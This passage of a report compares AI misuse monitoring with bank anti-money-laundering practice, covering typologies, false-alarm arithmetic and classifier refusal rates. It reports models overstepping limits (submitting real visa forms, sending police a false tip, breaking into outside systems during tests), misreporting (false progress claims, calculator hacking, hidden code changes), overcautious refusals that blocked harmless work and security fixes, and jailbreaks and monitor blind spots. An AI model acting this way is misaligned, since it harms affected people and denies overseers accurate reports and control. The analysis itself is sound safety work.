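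Stronger models also made better reviewers. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'. Sheahan concludes that o1, which OpenAI had released about a year earlier, was not a good enough reviewer.

Developers sometimes publish their findings about serious misuse in threat reports. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Threat reports can help other developers look for the same behaviour, but they cover only operations that the company detected and chose to describe. A rise in the number of reports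 might therefore mean that misuse increased, that detection improved or that the company published more of what it found.

### What developers cannot see

A developer can see the most when it keeps users' conversations from its own app, but much AI use happens in other ways.

Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, arrange for the developer not to retain their prompts or the model's replies. The developer can still run probes and classifiers while the model is answering, and can block a dangerous reply, but it can't read the exchange later. If it discovers a new method of fraud in June, it can search May's retained conversations for other people who used the method, but it can't search these customers' conversations. It will also struggle to reconstruct what happened if one of these customers reports an accident.

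Other customers build their own products on a model. A travel company might offer a chatbot to 50,000 holidaymakers and send all their messages to the developer through one account. If 30 of those messages look suspicious, the developer may not be able to tell whether they came from one persistent person or 30 curious ones. Blocking the account would cut off all the chatbot's users. Banks have the same difficulty when they handle payments for another bank, whose customers they don't know.

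The travel company could identify the person responsible, but it may have nobody whose job is to look. It also knows how the model's answers are used, which the developer often does not know. If an insurer uses a model to summarise claims, the developer might see thousands of reasonable summaries and never learn that the insurer's software rejects every claim with a short summary. When the customer uses the model through a cloud provider, the developer may see even less, because the provider may hold the logs.

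Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, normally receive no logs, though a company that hosts such a model for others can monitor its own servers. The availability of these models also makes misuse figures from monitored models harder to interpret. If a developer bans 500 scammers, misuse in its logs will fall, even if half of them continue their scams with an open-weight model the next day.

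## Libraries of known warning patterns

A bank can watch for a fraud it has never encountered if other banks have reported it and someone has written down how it works. Bankers call such a write-up a typology. It describes a method of wrongdoing and its observable signs. Many bank monitoring rules began as typologies published by FATF, FinCEN or a similar body. AI developers and researchers have built several catalogues of what has gone wrong with AI, but few of the entries describe signs a monitor could look for.

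### From stolen mail to a monitoring rule

A typology starts with closed cases and suspicious activity reports. A financial intelligence unit receives reports from every bank in the country, so its analysts may notice that 40 banks have each described a piece of the same scheme. The analysts remove the names, describe the method and list the signs a bank could observe. FATF does similar work across borders, using cases its member countries supply.

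In February 2023, FinCEN issued an alert about stolen checks, which it had prepared with the US Postal Inspection Service. Thieves were taking checks from the mail, washing off the ink with chemicals, and writing in a new name and often a larger amount. They or their helpers then deposited the checks and quickly moved the money. Banks had filed more than 680,000 reports of possible check fraud in 2022, nearly twice as many as the year before. The alert's list of warning signs included these:

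- A customer with no history of depositing checks suddenly deposits some, then withdraws or transfers the money.
- A customer complains that a check they mailed never reached the recipient.
- Faded handwriting is visible beneath darker handwriting on a check.

FinCEN warned that no single sign is enough to show wrongdoing. The first sign is the easiest to turn into a rule, but the bank has to decide what "suddenly" means. It might try this:

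1. Each day, find personal accounts that have deposited at least $5,000 in checks over the last five days, after a year without any.
2. Raise an alert if at least 80 percent of that money has left the account within three days of the deposit.

These numbers are invented. A real bank would test its own on last year's transactions, counting the alerts and seeing whether they included the stolen checks it already knew about. Some alerts would involve innocent customers, such as a person who received an insurance payout and bought a car.

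The other two signs require different data. The complaint is in the customer service records, which the monitoring system may never receive, and the handwriting is visible only in an image of the check. A bank that monitors only transactions could use just one of the three signs.

FinCEN also asked banks to put a set phrase in any report about this kind of theft so that its analysts could find the reports. Over the next six months it received 15,417 of them, covering $688 million. Its analysis, published in September 2024, found that thieves had altered the stolen checks in 44 percent of cases, used them as templates for counterfeits in 26 percent, and signed and deposited them in 20 percent. Banks can use this breakdown to write better rules. For example, washing a check to alter it leaves traces on the paper, and a counterfeit may carry a check number the account holder has already used.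 The figures show that banks adopted the typology, but not whether theft fell.

### The visa forms

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an episode that would make a good AI typology. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form during a test. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there.

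*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a State Department official dated one application to May and 19 to August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic discovered the episode in late September. If it had noticed the May application and written a rule to catch similar ones, it might have prevented the other 19.

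The May application was close to a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Industries such as aviation routinely collect reports of near misses because these events are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting such reports in AI.

### What the existing AI catalogues cover

Several public catalogues could hold a case like this one, but they were built for different purposes.

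| Catalogue | What it classifies | Could a monitor use it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Methods of attacking AI systems | Partly, since security staff can turn some methods into rules |
| AI Incident Database | Reported events, with separate labels for cause and harm | No, since the labels describe an event afterwards |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Causes in one scheme, areas of risk in another | No, since the categories are too broad |
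| Developers' threat reports | Methods that people use to misuse models | Sometimes, if a report lists specific clues |
| OpenAI's misalignment reports | Unwanted behaviour by models | Only after someone extracts the signs |

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that does research for the government, groups the attack methods in ATLAS by the attacker's goal, such as getting access or stealing data. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. ATLAS is the closest of these catalogues to a set of banking typologies. But it would be little help with the visa forms unless instructions hidden in a web page had led the model to file them, and nobody has reported that.

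The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public of alleged harm or near harm. It hosts several taxonomies (classification schemes), on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. One, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what a system was for, what technology it used and the technical cause of the failure. Each label is marked "known" or "potential", which helps when outsiders have to guess at the cause. Another, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the database's taxonomies to all its records.

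The MIT repository's causal scheme classifies a problem by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The visa case is hard to classify this way. The model submitted the forms deliberately, though nobody had told it to use the real website, and the applications reached a working government office during a test. The repository's other scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains, so two people could also choose different subdomains for the harm.

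Disagreements like these make incidents harder to count. So does the question of whether 20 applications are one incident or 20, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. They think several taxonomies can be useful, because a researcher studying causes needs different labels from one studying harm. A monitor instead needs a description of what the model does just before it submits the form.

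Reports from AI developers come closer to providing a library of warning patterns. Anthropic's threat report on the 2025 espionage campaign described a method other companies could look for. OpenAI's misalignment reports do the same for models that misbehave on their own. Anthropic has also published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. It wants developers to use such cases to measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. However, each company chooses its own cases and format, and no AI equivalent of FinCEN pools the underlying reports and writes up the common patterns.

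### A worked entry

The table presents the visa episode as an entry a developer could use. The context comes from the published accounts, but the signs and other details are plausible additions, because Anthropic has not published a full record of what the model did.

| Part | An agent moves from a practice website to a real one |
|---|---|
| Context | An agent has a task on a practice copy of a website. The copy fails, and the agent looks for another way to finish. |
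| Observable signs | A page fails to load, and the agent then searches for a similar one. It fills in a form at an address outside the test. Its final report says the task is complete without mentioning the change. |
| Innocent explanations | Staff moved the practice copy to a new address. The agent had permission to use the real site. It opened the real page only to read it. |
| Data needed | The instructions, a list of approved addresses, a log of pages opened and forms sent, and the agent's written reasoning. |
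| Response | Hold the form and ask the person who set the task. If the agent has already sent it, stop the agent, tell the website's owner, search old logs for similar cases and repair the practice copy. |

A simple rule would hold for review any form that an agent in a practice test tries to send to an unapproved address. If a practice page had failed earlier in the session, the rule would also mark the case as urgent. Reading other websites would not trigger the rule, which would spare reviewers many harmless alerts. Because the form is held before it is sent, a reviewer could prevent the mistake, whereas a bank often reviews a payment after the money has gone.

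The rule depends on an accurate list of approved addresses. If an engineer adds the whole State Department website so that agents can read its instructions, the rule will let the visa forms through. The developer should therefore approve reading and sending separately.

A second case from the same disclosure shows how narrow the rule is. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description,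 although the page contained no description. The tip never reached investigators because it was flagged as spam.

The rule for the visa forms would have missed this case, because there was no practice website and no page that failed to load. A broader rule could hold every form that a test agent tries to send to a police force or government office. It would catch both cases, but it would also interrupt tests in which the agent has permission to send such forms. The developer could run the broader rule for a month to see how often this happens. If it interrupts only a few tests a day, it is probably the better choice, since a false homicide tip could waste detectives' time or draw suspicion to an innocent person.

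Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts both cases in one category, "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company judged that all the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects. Its response went further than either rule. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations and plans to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is safer than relying on a new rule, but until access returns, Anthropic can't use these evaluations to see how its models behave on the live web.

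### Searching old logs for a new pattern

Once a developer has described a pattern, it can search its records for earlier cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a very large search of this kind. During tests of their hacking abilities, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to other organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

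Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The AI agents it had used to choose the transcripts had overlooked some. The company noticed this in August while gathering records for METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then read. The search found the same four incidents and no others at least as severe.

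Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. If a search catches each incident independently with probability d, it finds all four with probability d⁴, so a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic could test the search more thoroughly by planting 100 realistic fake incidents in the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

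Anthropic published these results on September 9, a few weeks before it discovered the visa forms. The two findings are consistent, because Anthropic considers the visa forms much less severe than the break-ins. But the timing shows that even an enormous search for one kind of incident can miss other kinds.

### Where known patterns fall short

Typologies are often late. Complaints of mail theft in the United States rose 161 percent in the year to February 2021, two years before FinCEN's alert. Criminals may have moved on to another method by the time banks have reported the old one, analysts have described it and programmers have written a rule for it.

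AI patterns may go out of date even faster, because developers replace models every few months and a new model may have different flaws. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy based on the technologies in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising a taxonomy makes new records harder to compare with old ones. A description of behaviour, such as "the agent sends a form to an address outside the test", should last longer than a description of a particular model's flaw.

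Publishing a warning sign can also help the people it is meant to catch. If a money launderer learns that banks look for checks followed by rapid withdrawals, he can leave the money in the account for two weeks. The delay gives the bank longer to discover the theft, so the sign is still of some use. The bank can also share the general method while keeping its exact thresholds secret.

Publishing an accident like the visa forms is less risky, since there is no sign that the model was trying to evade a monitor. When a model is deceptive, developers have reason to share some details only with each other and with the authorities, because later models may learn from published descriptions of monitoring. Anthropic also left out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That was reasonable, but it makes it harder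 for other developers to turn the cases into rules.

A bigger library is not always more useful. The Wolfsberg Group complains that banks try to prove to supervisors that they cover every published warning sign for every customer and product, even when their own data show that some signs lead to few or no cases worth investigating further. It argues that many published signs are theoretical or too general to turn into a rule. The group wants banks to concentrate on methods they have observed and to study the theoretical ones through occasional analysis.

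This is sensible advice for common crimes, because a bank soon learns which rules find them. But a rule may also find nothing because its threshold is wrong or because analysts don't recognise what they are seeing. And some AI failures are too dangerous to wait for. A developer who worries that a model could copy itself to an outside computer should have a rule for this before it happens. Such a rule might produce no alerts for years and cost almost nothing to run. The rules to drop first are those that raise hundreds of alerts a week and have never led to a real case. The number of harmless alerts worth tolerating depends on how bad the missed event would be.

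### Finding patterns that nobody has listed

People often notice problems that the software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. The study covered general incidents in working services, so the share may differ for misbehaving models. Still, the finding is a good reason to give users and staff an easy way to report anything odd, even if it fits no category.

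OpenAI's search for users whose mood worsened, described earlier, finds problems that nobody reported. The AI judges flagged individual conversations without a list of faults to look for. AI models then grouped the faults and summarised each group, which could reveal a possible new warning pattern across scattered conversations.

In one conversation that Sheahan describes, ChatGPT promised to work on something in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work in the background. The user waited for hours and asked it to hurry. ChatGPT kept reporting progress, then admitted that it could not do the work. The judge worked out from these contradictions that the promises had been false.

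A developer could turn this case into a rule that flags any reply promising to deliver work later when no background task is running. The rule would need an exception for products that do run tasks in the background. Detection would no longer depend on the user's mood, so the rule could catch the first false promise before anyone had waited for hours.

To check the method, OpenAI had the judges compare conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judges picked out differences users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's cooler tone, without being told to expect them. This suggests the method can find real patterns, but it doesn't show how many it misses.

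A rough calculation suggests that looking for violations of OpenAI's rules only in conversations where the user's mood worsened could miss most of them. Suppose moods worsen in 10 percent of conversations, and 2 percent of those contain a violation, compared with 1 percent of the others, which matches the twofold difference that OpenAI found. In 100,000 conversations there would be 200 violations where the mood worsened and 900 where it didn't. Reading only the first group would turn up twice as many violations per conversation as reading the second, but even a perfect judge would find only 18 percent of the total.

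The search would probably also miss GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, since users who got the right answer had no reason to be upset. The judges in OpenAI's comparison reported that GPT-5.1 was more honest than GPT-5, which may well have been true of the conversations they saw.

Developers therefore need searches that start in different places. One search could compare an agent's reports with its logs, which might reveal calculator hacking. Another could look for sessions unlike any the developer has seen. The Wolfsberg Group recommends that banks set aside data for this kind of experiment and use software to look for emerging patterns in the explanations investigators write when they close a case. Developers could do the same with their reviewers' notes, as long as reviewers record what they found strange even when they decide an alert was harmless.

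## The burden of false alarms

When harmful sessions are rare, reviewers can expect most alerts to be false, even if the monitor rarely makes a mistake. Suppose a developer monitors 10 million sessions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful sessions and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 9 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so a reviewer who opens an alert has less than one chance in 1,000 of finding a harmful session.

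### Precision and the base rate

A monitor's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. It depends on three numbers: the base rate b (the share of all sessions that are harmful), the detection rate d, and the false-positive rate f (the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags). The monitor correctly flags a share bd of all sessions and wrongly flags a share (1 − b)f, so:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

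In the example, b is one in a million, d is 0.9 and f is 0.001, which gives 9/10,009, or about 0.09 percent. The same monitor would look much better if harm were more common:

| Harmful sessions in 10 million | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Catching the tenth harmful session would barely change the last row. To make half of the alerts correct, the developer would have to cut false alerts from 10,000 to 9. Security staff have the same problem when they look for network intruders. Stefan Axelsson published a paper on it in 2000, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites that paper in a study of the rules security software uses to detect attacks.

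### Adding a second review

At ten minutes each, the 10,009 alerts would take one person about 1,670 hours to review, or most of a working year. Suppose an AI reviewer checks the alerts first, keeping 90 percent of the correct ones and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves about 108 alerts, 8 of them correct, which a person can review in 18 hours. Precision rises to 7.5 percent, but total detection falls to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), because the AI reviewer discards some real cases and can't recover the one the monitor missed.

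This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes, but they may share mistakes if, for instance, the developer trained both on the same examples. Suppose 500 of the false alerts come from security engineers whose ordinary work looks like an attack to both stages. The AI reviewer would keep all 500, plus 1 percent of the other false alerts, and people would have to read about 600 alerts to find the same 8 real cases.

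A shared blind spot for harmful sessions is harder to notice. If both stages miss the same tenth of them, the AI reviewer discards no real alerts and total detection stays at 90 percent. The reviewer will seem excellent because it never receives the harmful sessions it would miss. If the developer also has it read all the unflagged traffic as a backup, the two stages together will still miss 10 percent of harmful sessions, rather than the 1 percent they would miss if their mistakes were independent.

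Combining different kinds of monitor helps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the weapons classifiers described earlier, compared how different monitors scored a set of jailbreak attempts. A probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

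### How many bank alerts lead anywhere

The Bank Policy Institute, an association of large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. According to its report *Getting to Effectiveness*, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. They employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this and related compliance work. That is about $150 per alert, but the money also paid for customer checks and other duties, so the cost of reviewing an alert was lower.

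Some of the banks tracked whether law enforcement contacted them about a SAR. At those banks, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to such contact. If the same share applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to contact from law enforcement.

People often say that 95 percent of bank alerts are false positives, sometimes without naming a source. PCBB's *BID® Daily Newsletter* (2018), written for community bankers, credits a figure of "more than 90%" to unnamed research. The survey's totals give a similar number, since about 96 percent of alerts did not produce a report. This is only a rough guide to how many alerts were false, because several alerts can lead to one report and some reports begin with a teller instead of an alert. Analysts may also have closed real cases or reported innocent customers, and nobody knows how many of the banks' decisions not to report were right.

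EY (2018), an accounting firm's survey of banks in late 2017, found that the share of alerts leading to reports had not improved since 2014.

The 4 percent figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 63.9 million searches that year. In 88.6 percent of cases opened by Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators, at least one bank report was associated with the main suspect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), and more than 72 percent said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

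But these figures can overstate how useful the reports are. The figures include the reports that banks file automatically on cash transactions over $10,000, and a report about a suspect may have contributed nothing to the case. Only 11.7 percent of the IRS investigations began with a bank report. None of these sources shows what share of SARs ever helps anyone, and a bank would need to know that to decide whether it files too many.

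The number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) filed by financial institutions has grown from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day. The ten biggest filers sent about 45 percent of the reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

### Why banks report too much

A US bank that fails to report a money launderer can face a large fine, but nobody fines it for reporting an innocent customer. It therefore has a reason to file a report whenever in doubt, a practice known as defensive filing. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks were coming to believe they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

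Supervisors may add to the pressure. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the US Senate in January 2018, argued that bank examiners judged large banks by things they could count, such as alerts and reports, without knowing about or considering the banks' successes in helping to catch criminals. Baer was speaking for the banking industry, which wanted lighter rules, but FinCEN had described much the same behaviour.

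The economist Előd Takáts built a mathematical model of how this can backfire. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, describes a bank and a government that deal with a single transaction in four steps:

1. The bank pays to examine the transaction and sees a sign that points towards guilt or innocence. The sign is usually right.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs it something.
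3. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Suppose there are 1,000 such transactions, 100 of them are money laundering, and the sign is right 90 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they fit the model. The sign points to guilt in 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 innocent ones. If the bank reports these 180, half of its reports are correct. Of the other 820 transactions, only 10, or about 1.2 percent, are money laundering.

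In the model, the government's best level of effort is proportional to the chance that a transaction is money laundering. If the government uncovers the truth about a reported transaction 80 percent of the time, it does so only about 2 percent of the time for an unreported one. It then catches about 72 of the 100 launderers.

Now consider whether the bank should report a transaction that looks innocent. If the fine is F and the bank does not file, its expected loss is:

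0.012 × 0.02 × F ≈ F/4,200

If a report costs $100 to file, the bank does better to stay silent as long as the fine is below about $420,000. Above that, reporting everything is cheaper. The government then receives 1,000 reports and learns nothing from them, since every transaction has one. Each transaction is 10 percent likely to be money laundering, so the government puts the same moderate effort into all of them, uncovers the truth 16 percent of the time, and catches 16 launderers instead of 72.

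When fines are excessive, the bank reports every transaction, which is no better for catching launderers than if it had never looked at them. Very low fines have the same result, because the bank saves money by not examining anything. The number of launderers caught therefore rises as fines increase from zero, then falls when fines become excessive. Excessive fines are even worse than none, because the bank pays to examine and report every transaction for no benefit.

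Takáts also finds that the best fine gets smaller as money laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government investigates more and is more likely to discover cases the bank did not report, so the bank faces more risk even if the fine stays the same. Takáts suggests either reducing fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting and raise the limit on useful fines to about $840,000. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so banks would have a reason to file fewer weak reports without paying more overall.

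Takáts offers some evidence from the United States, where fines and reports rose steeply from the late 1990s, while prosecutions for money laundering fell after peaking in 1999. This fits the model, but prosecutors' priorities may also have changed, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The model's biggest simplification is that the government sees only whether a report exists. Real SARs explain why the bank is suspicious, so an investigator can tell a detailed account of odd wire transfers from a vague note about a cash deposit. Investigators can also ignore weak reports until they need to search for a particular name. Extra reports still take time to sort, but they are unlikely to make the good ones worthless.

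Evidence from Italy also suggests that pressure on banks does more than produce needless reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after supervisors inspected them. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Some of these banks had probably been reporting too little. Pressure seems to improve reporting more at a careless bank than at one that already reports everything it finds doubtful.

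### How often AI safeguards block harmless requests

AI developers also have reasons to be overcautious, but they can often block a request instead of reporting it. The burden of an unnecessary block falls mostly on the user, whereas an unnecessary bank report mostly wastes investigators' time.

Anthropic has measured how often its weapons classifiers raise false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version on 5,000 real conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested a newer version by scoring real requests from Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. A probe sent 5.5 percent of the traffic to a second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of all requests.

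At those rates, 100 million exchanges would lead to 5.5 million second looks and 50,000 refusals. The drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent overstates the improvement, since the two tests used different traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own comparison of the designs, their version of the older one refused 0.073 percent. The newer design's main advantages were that it was much harder to get around and needed only 3.5 percent as much computing power.

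A refusal rate differs from a false-positive rate because some refusals are correct. But if real attempts to get help with a weapon are rare enough, nearly all refusals must be mistakes. If one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt and the system refuses one in 2,000, at most one in 50 of its refusals can be correct.

The average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Suppose biologists send one in every 1,000 exchanges and receive half of the refusals. The overall refusal rate is still 0.05 percent, but the system refuses 25 percent of biologists' requests. This kind of concentration is a real risk, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

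In some tests, models have refused a large share of harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either, so it did not obstruct harmless work, but it also provided no protection through refusals.

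About 80 percent of Opus 4.8's refusals were for toxin stand-ins, but stand-ins made up half of the test set. If only one sequence in 1,000 were dangerous, the same refusal rates would mean that only about 0.4 percent of refusals were correct. A developer therefore can't use the share of refusals that are correct on a balanced test set to predict how many real users it will wrongly turn away.

### The safety margin in Fable 5

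Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It set its classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless but had a small chance of being dangerous, a range it calls the safety margin. In biology, it blocked almost everything. When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model normally answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

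Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's figure of fallbacks in under 5 percent of sessions. For someone who used the model mainly for biology, the share would have been close to 100 percent. After two months of work on the classifier, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People could then get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Fable 5 still blocked much professional research, including virology, toxicology and molecular design.

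Anthropic reasoned that a single success by someone building a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Accepting a less precise classifier seems reasonable for harm of that size, particularly since most users rarely ask about biology. The case for accepting one is weaker for common tasks such as fixing code.

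A dispute soon after the release shows how pressure to prevent misses can increase false alarms. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

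Anthropic was in a similar position to the bank in Takáts's model. One missed case had made its product unavailable to all users for more than two weeks, and no authority would have penalised it for blocking too much. But it had to consider its customers, who could complain or leave. A bank faces less of this pressure because it must keep a report secret from the customer it concerns.

### What happens to people who are wrongly flagged

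A senior product engineer who blogs as techtipsy asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for security problems in a product the engineer was responsible for. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it from making it. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) complains that an exemption would have meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any special protection from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The post also points out that criminals can avoid this process by using models without safeguards.

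This is one angry account, but the complaint is fair. Anthropic says it does not intend Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block harmless uses such as fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities. When a safeguard prevents such a repair, the product stays open to attack for longer, so a false alarm can reduce security as well as waste time.

The user may not know what caused the block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memories of earlier conversations. A student could trigger a block if the model reads a web page that mentions a toxin. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those about biology. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, and only in the categories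 with the fewest false positives. Users whose harmless requests are blocked in those categories are still charged.

False alarms do less harm when the request falls back to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of agent tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it did itself, while the pass rate was 17.6 percent for tasks its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. Some of the gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder. A somewhat worse answer is usually better than none, provided users know which model they are getting. Anthropic initially hid its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop other frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later made them visible, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

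False alarms can harm bank customers more seriously than chatbot users and leave them less chance to object. A person who loses a bank account can have trouble receiving wages or paying rent, whereas someone whose chatbot switches models can usually finish the task another way. A bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering. Most people in that position would never find out about the report, because it is confidential, though they might notice when the bank closes their account. From a survey, GAO estimated that 80 percent of banks near the US border with Mexico (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts because of money laundering risk. Some of those customers may have been criminals, so the figure does not show how many were wrongly cut off.

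### Reducing false alarms

A second review is often the easiest way to reduce false alarms, because the developer can add it without changing the original monitor. It works best when a short delay does little harm. A bank can take days to investigate a cash deposit, but a classifier that guards against weapons instructions has to work before the user reads the answer. Anthropic's two-stage system does this by running while the model is still generating the answer. A developer should test the stages together rather than just multiply their separate scores.

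Another option is to set different thresholds for different risks. Suppose wrongly blocking a request does $1 of harm and letting a dangerous one through does $10,000 of harm. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, blocking is worthwhile when:

p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 1

This means blocking any request with more than about a 0.01 percent chance of being dangerous, even if that causes thousands of false alarms for each real case. If the possible harm is only $10, the threshold rises to about 9 percent. Reducing the harm from each false alarm, for instance by giving the user a weaker model instead of a refusal, also justifies a lower threshold. The estimates of harm will be rough, but a developer that makes them has to explain why it treats a debugging request as cautiously as a question about a virus.

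Anthropic applies a version of this to cybersecurity. It aims to block all requests for things like ransomware, and for now it also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as writing exploits. It allows many lower-risk requests but blocks a large share of them as part of the safety margin. Programmes that verify professionals could help separate their requests from attackers', but techtipsy's experience suggests that these programmes need to be quick and collect only necessary personal information.

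Banks likewise concentrate on customers they consider high-risk, so that more of their alerts come from groups with a higher base rate. This does not guarantee useful reports. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, banks filed suspicious activity reports on a median of about 6 percent of high-risk customers, and law enforcement followed up on only 0.3 percent. A bank can also reduce false alarms by capping the number of alerts, as U.S. Bank did, but then its staff never see many of the real cases.

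Any method of silencing false alarms can create gaps in detection. When a security rule keeps flagging a harmless program, staff often add an exception for it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that such exceptions accumulate and tend to persist in collections of detection rules. An attacker who can make an attack resemble the harmless program may go unnoticed. Each exception should therefore have an expiry date, after which someone has to decide whether it is still needed.

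Feedback from people who use the reports could show which alerts are worth raising. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* proposes that law enforcement record each time it uses a SAR in an investigation, and that FinCEN then calculate how often reports from different kinds of institution prove useful. Banks would not need a score for every report. FinCEN already meets banks and investigators through a voluntary programme, FinCEN Exchange, but regular figures would help a bank tell whether its own filing is improving. Supervisors would have to use these figures carefully, because a bank judged mainly on its success rate might report only the most obvious crimes.

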